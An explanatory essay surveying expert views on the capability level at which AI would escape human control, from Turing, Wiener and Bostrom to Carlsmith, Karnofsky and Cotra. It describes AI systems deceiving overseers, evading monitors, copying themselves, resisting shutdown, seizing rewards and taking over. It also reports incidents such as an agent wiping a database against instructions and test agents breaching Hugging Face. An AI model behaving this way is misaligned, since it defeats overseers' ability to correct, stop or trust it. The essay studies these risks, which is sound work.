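# At what capability level would AI become uncontrollable? How expert estimates formed and why they differ

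## What it means for AI to become uncontrollable

Loss of control is a situation in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear path to regaining it. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised this worry in the early decades of computing. In 2025, a California statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both gave developers duties concerning loss of control, according to the *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025).

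Experts who accept that loss of control could happen disagree about the danger point, the level of capability at which it becomes a serious possibility. Some put it at AI that matches people, some at AI that can copy itself and keep itself running, some at AI that is better than people at AI research, and some only at AI far more capable than any human. Others think that capability level alone doesn't determine whether loss of control is a serious possibility.

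### Active and passive loss of control

The definition above comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which sums up the research for governments. Its glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it. So a chatbot that gets facts wrong is unreliable but still under control, because its operator can correct it or switch it off.

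People can lose control of AI in two ways. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine it, for instance by disabling the software that monitors them or by copying themselves to computers that their developers cannot reach. In passive loss of control, people hand decisions to AI because it makes them well or cheaply, until they can no longer take those decisions back, even though the AI does not resist. For example, a government's tax, benefits and procurement offices might all run on AI and no longer employ anyone who could do the work by hand. Passive loss may require much less capable AI, since it depends mostly on how much people rely on the systems. The literature on danger points is largely about active loss. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter on loss of control to it, and Stix and colleagues leave gradual human disempowerment out of the Playbook.

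Other definitions are broader. The EU code covers the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not they could regain it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) similarly describes people no longer being able to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. Stix and colleagues point out that the EU wording, read literally, already covers a model that cheats on a test to get a higher score, since its user failed to direct it reliably. An expert who defines loss of control this broadly can say that AI has already passed the danger point, while one who requires "no clear path" back can agree on all the facts and say that the same systems are nowhere near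 it.

### Three degrees of severity

Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wrote the Playbook partly to clear up this confusion. They read 130 works on advanced AI and its risks, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They rated each scenario by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). They then set two thresholds. The lower is about $1.4 billion of damage, which is an inflation-adjusted version of a threshold the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to identify national-level events. The upper is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

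Deviation, the category below the lower line, is when an AI system departs from what people intended and does some harm, but people can stop it easily and cheaply. One coding system wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a code terminal.) Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control, but they say some cases may be early warnings of it.

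Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and at high cost. In one scenario the Playbook takes from Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of the infrastructure behind critical services, and hospitals and ports barely function. People eventually pull the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects everyone; the standard example is human extinction. Eight of the 12 concrete scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

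The chart behind these degrees is weaker than it looks because Stix and colleagues used one estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so the scenarios could only fall along a diagonal. The chart has no place for an enormous disaster that was quick to stop, or for a small one that nobody could stop. The second omission matters here because a self-copying program that did little harm, but that nobody could delete, would be outside human control by the Safety Report's definition and still fall below the $1.4 billion line. The vocabulary is still useful, because an expert who fears a long infrastructure failure will look for quite different abilities in a model than one who fears extinction.

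### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions that would all have to hold for an AI system to get out of control, so capability alone is not enough.

The first is capability. Their list includes a system's ability to plan and act over long periods without help, deceive people, work out what people believe and intend, recognise when it is being tested, evade monitoring, persuade, and make and maintain copies of itself. A system would need several of these abilities together, in sequence and outside the laboratory. In February 2026 they judged that current systems showed early forms of these abilities but fell short of the level needed for loss of control, though experts did not agree on what that level was.

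The second condition is propensity, or how readily a system uses a capability against its developers' or users' wishes. Someone could instruct a system to undermine control, but the more common worry is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. This can go unnoticed during training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had become competent at reaching that place instead of collecting the coin.

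Propensity and capability are therefore separate, and greater capability can make problems with propensity worse. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reproduces a passage from the UN panel's brief that explains the difference. Greater competence often reduces failures caused by an AI system's ignorance or random error. But if the system's actions consistently serve an aim that conflicts with the user's, better planning can strengthen the unwanted behaviour.

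The third condition is a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. The most important features of the setting are how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has authority to do. An agent with an account at a cloud computing company can start new servers and perhaps move its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto them, while a customer service chatbot running on the same model cannot. Stix and colleagues give a military example, contrasting an AI system that only scans and transliterates archive documents with one that works inside a targeting system.

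An expert who puts the danger point at human-level AI is thus claiming that systems of that ability, with the aims they are likely to have and the access people are likely to give them, could escape control. The same expert could reasonably raise the danger point if developers found a way to make models reliably accept correction, and should lower it if companies gave less capable agents unrestricted access to power grids and payment systems.

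Stix and colleagues would loosen the second condition, because they think an ordinary malfunction in a well-aligned system could also cause a disaster if the system had enough ability and access. They also doubt that people can always control the third condition, since a much more advanced system might persuade them to grant it wider permissions or find its own way around the limits. Above some level, capability alone would then come close to determining whether people lose control. Experts who accept this argument have a reason to name a single capability level, while those who doubt it have a reason to say that levels mean little apart from the setting.

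People can also agree on the three conditions but weigh them differently. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said in the panel's statement that all three occurred together in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel mistook a failure of corporate and environmental oversight for a failure of the model's alignment.

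### Four candidate danger points

Four abilities come up again and again as the place where control might fail.

- Human-level AI is AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work. Wordings vary. Bengio and colleagues, for example, define the related term "artificial general intelligence" more demandingly, as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.
- Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to copy itself to new computers, obtain resources such as money and processing power, and keep running without human help.
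- Superhuman AI research ability is the ability to design, train and improve AI systems better than the best human researchers do.
- Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains.

These thresholds measure different things and do not form a single scale. Human-level AI requires breadth. Autonomous replication requires a set of practical skills, which a system could have while being mediocre at nearly everything else. AI research ability requires depth in one profession. Superintelligence requires both breadth and a high level of ability, so by definition it cannot arrive before human-level AI. The definitions leave open whether replication or research ability comes before or after human-level AI.

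The order in which AI will reach these danger points is even harder to guess because real systems have uneven abilities. Bengio and colleagues call present capabilities "jagged". In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of six problems, while a pop-up advertisement on a website could still derail an AI agent's whole task. Abilities were also uneven within one candidate danger point, autonomous replication. When the UK AI Security Institute tested two models on the steps involved, they did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at the other steps. These results date from 2025, and later models may well have closed these gaps, but there is no reason to expect the next gaps to follow the order of the list. AI could overtake the best AI researchers, whose work is mostly code and mathematics,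 and still fail at much ordinary office work, or it could learn to copy and sustain itself well before it matched a good lawyer.

### How capable, how likely, how soon

A danger point is the level of capability at which AI would become uncontrollable. Public debate often confuses this with how likely loss of control is and how soon it might happen. An expert can have a firm view on any one of these and no idea about the others. Surveys mostly cover likelihood and timing, and two experts who agree on both can still disagree widely about the level.

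Two hypothetical experts, Ruth and Daniel, both put the probability of a catastrophe from loss of control by 2050 at 10%. They both expect autonomous replication in 2028 and superintelligence in 2040. But Ruth thinks AI becomes dangerous once it can replicate autonomously, while Daniel thinks it becomes dangerous only at superintelligence.

Ruth and Daniel both put the risk by 2050 at 10%, but they distribute it differently over time. Ruth spreads it over the 22 years from 2028 to 2050. If the risk is the same every year, that is a little under 0.5% a year, or about 5.6% in total by 2040. Daniel sees almost no risk before 2040 and puts the whole 10% in the last ten years, at slightly over 1% a year.

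Suppose that in 2029 a company finishes a model that can, in tests, rent servers under a false identity, copy its weights onto them, and earn enough from freelance programming to pay for them for months. The model is no better at AI research than a competent junior researcher, and its long-range plans are poor.

Ruth would say that this model has reached a dangerous level, because if a copy escaped, nobody could be sure of finding all the further copies. She would want the company to keep the model away from its own weights and the open internet without waiting for proof that it is misaligned. Daniel would call it a serious but fairly familiar security problem. Escaped copies might do expensive damage, but he thinks people would still have a clear way to regain control by out-planning the copies, cutting off their income and hunting them down. He would reserve the drastic restrictions for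 systems that people could not outwit.

Ruth and Daniel have read the same test results and agree on what the model can do, but they disagree about whether people can lose control of something less clever than themselves. A shortage of computer chips would push back both experts' dates, and a training method that made misalignment rarer would lower both their probabilities, but neither would resolve that disagreement. The relevant evidence would be how long an escaped system less clever than people could survive a determined effort to remove it.

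## From 1951: superintelligence as the point where control fails

The oldest view is that people will lose control of machines once the machines are much cleverer than people. Alan Turing raised the possibility twice in 1951. In one talk, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", though even then people ought to feel humbled. In the other, he was less hopeful. He thought machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. Turing didn't say how much cleverer than people the machines would have to be before turning off the power no longer kept them under control.

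### From Wiener to Bostrom

The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought that people could lose control of machines no more intelligent than themselves. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that this could happen if a machine acted faster than its operators could follow, because it may do its damage before they know they should stop it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time in those six months, but he didn't know that he should.

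Wiener also gave a real example, draughts programs that learned from past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He wrote that such programs had already escaped their makers' completely effective control. That is a very strict standard of control, since anyone could still unplug the computer. But he thought intelligence made the problem worse. A slave owner wants a slave who is both clever and obedient, and Wiener thought nobody could fully have both.

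The statistician I. J. Good moved the discussion to machines far above human ability. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and thought that whether this led to utopia or human extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is close to what people now call superintelligence. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected runaway improvement, a feedback loop that later came to be seen as a danger point in its own right. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thus treated control as a condition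 people would have to meet, hopefully with the machine's help, and didn't argue that ultraintelligence would end it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good's machine would not be a human tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested keeping superhuman machines behind physical barriers or rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about 114 years to think for every hour that passed for the masters, and would eventually offer some "helpful advice" that led to escape. Vinge thought rules inside the machine's mind would also fail, because rules strict enough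 to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and human competition would favour the unrestricted one.

Vinge called a mind that is merely faster than a human's "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would also differ in quality, and he doubted that a dog's mind would ever reach a human insight, even if it ran fast enough to live a thousand years. The prisoner in the house is only weakly superhuman, so if the story works, control fails some way below strong superintelligence. I find the story very unconvincing as it stands, because the prisoner can think for a century but learns about the masters only at their pace, and they can cut the power whenever they like. It becomes more convincing once the masters want real work from the prisoner, since they then have to supply far more information and act on far more of the advice.

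The AI researcher Steve Omohundro asked what would make a machine resist its operators. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) describes tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted" in sufficiently advanced AI of any design. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is turned off, so it will try to stop anyone from turning it off. More hardware and energy would help it play, so it will break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. If programmers put barriers around its code to stop it improving itself, it will treat the barriers as problems to solve. Omohundro never said how powerful an AI would have to be to behave this way.

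In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated these ideas more carefully and defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence doesn't by itself make a machine kind. (Mark Waser had argued in 2008 that ethics is an attractor for intelligent behaviour, which would make very capable systems less of a threat.) The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some subgoals, such as survival, are useful for a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because, he noted, most people have good reason to file a tax return but nobody has a drive to do it. He also argued that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice which subgoals would serve it.

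Two years later, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) added the idea of the treacherous turn. In Bostrom's story, driverless lorries crash and military drones kill civilians. Engineers make the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Bostrom argues that this is true of weak systems, but that "when smart, smarter is more dangerous", because a system with unwanted aims has a reason to behave better as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to do as it likes.

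The turn can happen without a plot, when an AI becomes able to pursue the same goal in a new way. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and pleasant and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably.

### The classic argument in four premises

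These ideas combine into an argument that most later writers either defend or attack.

1. Somebody builds an AI system that is far more able than people at planning, science, persuasion and strategy.
2. Some subgoals, such as staying switched on, keeping its present aims and gathering resources, help with almost any aim, so the system will pursue them unless its developers prevent it.
3. While the system is too weak to win a conflict with people, it behaves well, and tests at that stage do not reveal what it will do later.
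4. The system's lead eventually gives it a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to take over the world, after which nobody can stop it.

If all four hold, people lose control permanently and without a useful warning. The argument also assumes misalignment, because a system that wanted exactly what people want could gather resources without harming them. The orthogonality thesis implies only that misalignment is possible, since Bostrom states that it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, not how easily people could build a particular one. Wiener had already given one reason to expect trouble. People are bad at stating their purposes, and a machine might carry out a request exactly as worded, as the genie and the monkey's paw do in stories.

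Writers in this tradition assume a large gap in ability, but none of them says how large it has to be. That presumably depends on what each side starts with. A grandmaster who starts with an extra queen will usually beat the best chess engine in a slow game, despite being a much weaker player. People would begin a conflict with an AI system holding the power stations, the factories and the armies, so a system slightly cleverer than its developers might still lose. Researchers who have set weaker AI models to oversee stronger ones have generally found that oversight, the ability to see, understand and correct what a system does, gets worse as the gap grows. These results support the claim that a wider gap makes control harder, but they don't show how wide it must be for control to fail.

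The premise about subgoals doesn't require superhuman ability. A system needs only an aim that reaches into the future and enough foresight to see that a shutdown would get in the way. Plenty of systems well below human level could meet that description, and a planning program with a crude model of its own off switch might already do so. Bostrom derives self-preservation for agents whose final goal "extends some way into the future", and the argument is much weaker for a system whose only goal is to finish its current task and then stop. Yann LeCun denies that AI would seek power at all. Omohundro's qualification, "unless explicitly counteracted", also leaves room for developers to train the tendency away. Even if the tendency remains, a chess robot that tries to stop people unplugging it but does so badly is only a nuisance.

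Strategic good behaviour requires more, because the system has to model its overseers, recognise roughly when they are watching, and give up something now for the sake of its later aims. Human con artists and double agents do all this, so human-level ability is enough, and something less might do. But the premise also requires good judgment about timing. A system clever enough to think of deceiving its developers but not clever enough to get away with it would make a clumsy attempt, and they would catch it. If abilities rise slowly, systems will spend longer at this in-between level, and developers should have many failed attempts to study. There may be none if abilities rise quickly, or if the first systems able to deceive are already good at it. The premise is also hard to test, because an obedient system and one waiting for a chance to disobey would both behave well.

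Only the decisive advantage needs strongly superhuman ability, and only if one system that starts with little has to defeat everyone else while they resist. If people had already given AI systems control of banks, weapons and electricity, or if very many systems acted together, each system could be much less capable. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, also separates the level at which an agent can take what it wants by force from the level at which it can resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. A system could resist shutdown long before it could take over anything, and that could already leave people with no clear path back to control.

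The case for putting the danger point as high as superintelligence therefore depends on the last premise and on a demanding standard for what counts as losing control. Someone who accepts the premises about subgoals and concealment but worries about a smaller disaster should put the danger point lower.

### The computability argument

Some researchers have tried to replace this reasoning with a proof. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* that total containment is impossible in principle because of the limits of computation. Their proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed in 1936 that no single program can do this correctly for every program and every input.

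On their account, containing a superintelligence requires a checker that examines any program together with its input, decides whether running it would harm people, and allows the program to run only if it would not harm them. The proof that no such checker can exist goes as follows.

1. Suppose that somebody has written a checker that always gives the right answer.
2. Take any harmless program, call it T, and an input for it. Nobody needs to know whether T ever stops.
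3. Write a second program, which first runs T on that input and then, if T stops, does something that harms people.
4. The second program harms people if T stops, and does no harm if T runs forever, because it never reaches the harmful step.
5. Give the second program to the checker. If the answer is "harmful", T stops. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
6. The checker has therefore solved the halting problem for T, and the same trick works for every other program. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there is no such checker.

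Alfonseca and colleagues add that, for similar reasons, no general procedure can decide whether a given machine is superintelligent.

The mathematics is correct, but the proof shows very little about superintelligence because none of its six steps depends on how clever a program is. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a universal computer can run, but so can an ordinary laptop with enough memory. If the theorem showed that superintelligence was uncontrollable, it would show the same about laptops. The theorem applies equally at every level of ability, so it cannot be used to identify the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

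It also concerns all possible programs at once. No checker is right about every program, but this doesn't mean there is some program that no checker can be right about. Anyone can prove that a program that adds two and two and then stops is harmless. Developers can restrict themselves to designs that they know how to check. In 2009, for example, a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification says.

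There are other ways round the theorem. A checker can return "can't tell" and refuse to run the program, which keeps people safe but also blocks some harmless programs. An operator can also limit a program to a fixed number of steps, such as a million, and find out whether it stops within that limit by running it. Real AI systems are still hard to verify, because a modern model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and nobody has a precise specification of "harms people" to check it against. These are serious practical difficulties, and the halting problem doesn't settle whether developers can overcome them.

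### Yampolskiy's broader claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and a later book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), that advanced AI can never be fully controllable. His argument doesn't rely on any one theorem. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a service station. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and might take the passenger to a gym because exercise would do them good.

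Yampolskiy argues that people give up control as the car becomes more helpful. The car that follows orders literally may kill its passenger. The car that acts on its own judgment of what is best keeps the passenger safe, but the passenger is no longer in charge. He thinks people cannot have both safety and control when dealing with something much smarter than they are. He also argues that explicit control can't extend to every possible order, because an AI ordered to disobey would violate the order whether it obeyed or disobeyed.

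The natural reply is that his standard is too high. An army recruit can't consistently follow the order "disobey me" either, yet armies function. A car that doesn't stop in the fast lane when told to can still be under control in the Safety Report's sense, because it stops at the first safe place. Nobody requires aircraft or power stations to be safe in every logically possible situation.

Yampolskiy can answer that planes are different because the aviation industry can still fix planes after a crash. If a superintelligent system makes ten million important decisions and goes wrong once in a million, it goes wrong about ten times, and people might be unable to recover from one of those failures. This is a better argument than the paradox, but it works only if a single failure could put the system permanently beyond correction, which is again the premise about decisive advantage. If people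 can usually recover from a failure, an imperfect method of control may be good enough.

### The position since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give the most uncompromising recent version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has long studied this problem. By superintelligence they mean a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of predicting and steering. They argue that if anyone builds one with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die.

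Yudkowsky and Soares's main addition to the classic argument is about how companies make AI. Engineers train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting aims to differ from the ones the engineers wanted. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. They also compare the engineers' task to launching a space probe. However much engineers test a probe on the ground, its first real flight is in conditions they have never reproduced, and nobody can repair it after launch.

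The comparison with a probe describes the treacherous turn well and explains why the book puts so little weight on reassuring tests. The book's certainty also requires that training miss the intended aims almost every time, and that the miss stay hidden or uncorrected until the system can overpower humans. The evolution analogy only partly supports the first requirement, because developers inspect their results and try again, which has no counterpart in evolution. Someone who thinks that training usually gets the aims roughly right, or that slightly superhuman systems would fail visibly first, can accept much of the book and still reject the claim in its title.

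Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know exactly where the danger point is. In their book's illustrative story, an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control before it becomes superintelligent. They want an international body to monitor any collection of more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, a limit far below what companies use to train leading models. They set it so low because nobody can calculate how much computing power would be too much.

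The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible. The accompanying text defines superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

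Signing the statement is weaker evidence than it may seem of where a person thinks control fails. People who think it fails at human-level AI have good reason to support a ban on more capable systems, and so do people who fear mass unemployment, which the statement also mentions. The definition of superintelligence is demanding, too. A system that outdid everyone at hacking, persuasion and weapons research but was mediocre at many other cognitive tasks would not qualify, although it would have most of the abilities that the classic argument relies on.

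## From 2019: human-level systems in large numbers

From 2019, several researchers argued that people could lose control of AI less capable than the strongly superhuman machine in Bostrom's scenario. They thought large numbers of systems about as capable as skilled people might be enough, because companies could run millions of them at once, day and night, and would put many of them in charge of important things.

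### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Paul Christiano wrote the best-known early statement while he was a researcher at OpenAI. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two routes to loss of control, both slower than the scenario it rejects, in which one malicious system takes its makers by surprise.

The first is mostly passive loss of control. It arises because AI is better at pursuing goals that people can measure, and it is easier to reduce reported crime than to reduce crime. As AI takes over more of the work of police forces and companies, police systems may lower complaints by hiding their own failures, and company systems may raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. People fix the measures until the work becomes too complicated for them, then hand that to AI as well. Christiano thinks everyone may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because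 people really will be getting richer for a time.

In the second route, AI systems actively seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would score well, because doing good work is a good way to get influence. Such systems would behave well until people could no longer recover from a mass failure of automation. Christiano expects control to be lost during a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster, when a few automated systems fail and cause others to fail. It could also be lost without bloodshed, if generals gave an order and the automated army ignored it.

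Christiano doesn't say how capable these systems have to be. He thinks monitoring works only while the monitors can outthink the systems they monitor, which suggests the systems would have to at least match the people and software checking them. But the turning point in his story is a level of dependence on AI, so two countries running the same model could be on opposite sides of it. He also says he expects something more like the single-system picture if progress is fast enough.

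### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, turned the worry into an explicit argument in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). The paper considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand, with reasonable accuracy, how gaining and keeping power would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), and they need not be superintelligent.

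The later edition, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
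| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use do seek power this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

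Carlsmith wrote these figures in 2021. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not change the individual figures. He warns readers not to rely on any of them. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Splitting an argument into more steps also tends to lower the overall probability, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability.

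The figures are more useful for separating how capable AI must be to escape human control from how likely it is to do so. Dividing the 5.1% by the probability of the first premise gives about 8%, Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible by then. He therefore thought such systems were capable enough to make loss of control a serious possibility, but still expected people to keep control. Even after $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, he thought people would more likely than not prevent a permanent loss of control.

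The argument doesn't require a single AI system to dominate. Carlsmith writes that no single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still powerless. He admits that the comparison is far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and they had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people have a lot of say in how they build AI.

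### How many copies could the training computers run?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Carlsmith's, gave a figure for "a lot" and argued that human-level systems could defeat humanity if for some reason they all tried to. He addressed their motives in a companion piece, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, where he argued that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems.

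Karnofsky's calculation relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Cotra (2022) explains in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* that training a model generally means running it for a huge number of subjective years, so whoever trained it has enough chips to run a great many copies. Karnofsky took his framework from an earlier report of hers and imagined a system, built around 2036, that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer.

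1. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) arithmetic operations a second.
2. Training the system took 10³⁰ operations.
3. Dividing the second number by the first gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time.
4. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years.
5. The computation that trained one system could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year each.

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million copies, which is 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. He treats this number as a starting point because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computation.

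The calculation has two explicit numerical assumptions and three implicit ones. The comparison below shows how the 317 million would change if one assumption changed tenfold and the others stayed the same.

| Assumption | Value used | Tenfold change one way | Tenfold change the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed for training | 10³⁰ | 10²⁹: 32 million | 10³¹: 3.2 billion |
| Operations per second to run a copy | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵: 32 million | 10¹³: 3.2 billion |
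| Time the computers take to do that much computation | 1 year | 10 years: 32 million | 5 weeks: 3.2 billion |
| Computers running copies, compared with those used for training | The same number | A tenth: 32 million | Ten times as many: 3.2 billion |
| Work done by each copy | One skilled remote worker | A tenth: worth 32 million workers | Ten times: worth 3.2 billion workers |

Two tenfold errors in the same direction would give 3.2 million or 32 billion copies. Errors in the first two assumptions are unlikely to be independent, though, because a bigger model usually takes more computation both to train and to run, and these changes partly cancel out. Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run a model is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's earlier report, which raises the number of copies, but he says that the report's central assumptions taken together would give even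 more, at a later date. Models that reason at length before they answer would reduce the number, because they use more computation for each task.

Running each copy faster doesn't increase the total work done if the computation it uses rises in proportion. Cotra estimates that AI chips could use each of a model's parameters about 100 times as often per second as the brain uses each synapse. If each copy thinks 100 times faster and uses 100 times the computation, the same computers can run only 3.2 million copies. Working around the clock does increase the total. A week has 168 hours, so 317 million copies that never stop work as many hours as about 1.3 billion people with 40-hour weeks.

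The count could be much too high and still matter, because even 3.2 million skilled workers would be more than any company employs. The weakest assumption is the last one in the table. Three hundred million copies of one model may well produce the same idea at the same time, and many would have to wait for the same laboratory, so their output could be far below that of 300 million different scientists.

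### From copies to loss of control

Cotra describes how such a population might escape its owners' control. In her scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks and rewards it when human evaluators like the result. Evaluators make mistakes, so Alex sometimes gets more reward for telling them what they want to hear than for being honest. In the laboratory this does little harm, and Alex passes every safety test.

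Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research. They design better chips, make money and improve their own software, which leads to more and better copies. The staff can soon follow events only about as well as someone from 1700 could follow a speeded-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can reward Alex only for crude signs of success, such as rising profits, and Alex's surest way to get reward is now to take control of the rewards. If Magma catches an attempt and penalises it, the penalty may teach Alex to wait for a better chance.

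Cotra says that this isn't how she expects AI to develop. She assumes for the sake of argument that companies race ahead and take only basic precautions against a takeover. The copies also don't remain at human level for long, since they spend their time on research that improves them. Her story therefore makes human-level AI the place where people begin to lose control, and leaves open how much better the systems have become by the time nobody can get it back. (Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later used a similar image, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".)

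These four writers did not reach their views separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgments would be. Karnofsky used Cotra's estimates, Cotra names Christiano as the person who most influenced her views on alignment, and Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to about these questions are heavily selected for being worried about them.

### Below human level, and the mix of abilities

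Karl von Wendt argued in 2022 that AI might become uncontrollable at an even lower level of capability, without general human-level ability. He calls an AI uncontrollable if it can get around nearly all human attempts to correct its decisions or limit its influence, and he treats this as a game that the AI can win without being good at everything. It needs to understand that it is part of its own plans, and to be better than its opponents at the skills the situation requires. For example, it might rely heavily on skill at manipulating people and hardly need to be able to move around a room.

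Von Wendt is right that breadth isn't itself a requirement. But chess and Go, where AI has beaten everyone, have fixed rules, and people trying to stop an AI system can change the rules. They can cut its network connection or send someone to the building. A system that has to get around nearly all such measures must have few weaknesses, so von Wendt's demanding definition still requires some of the breadth he wanted to leave out.

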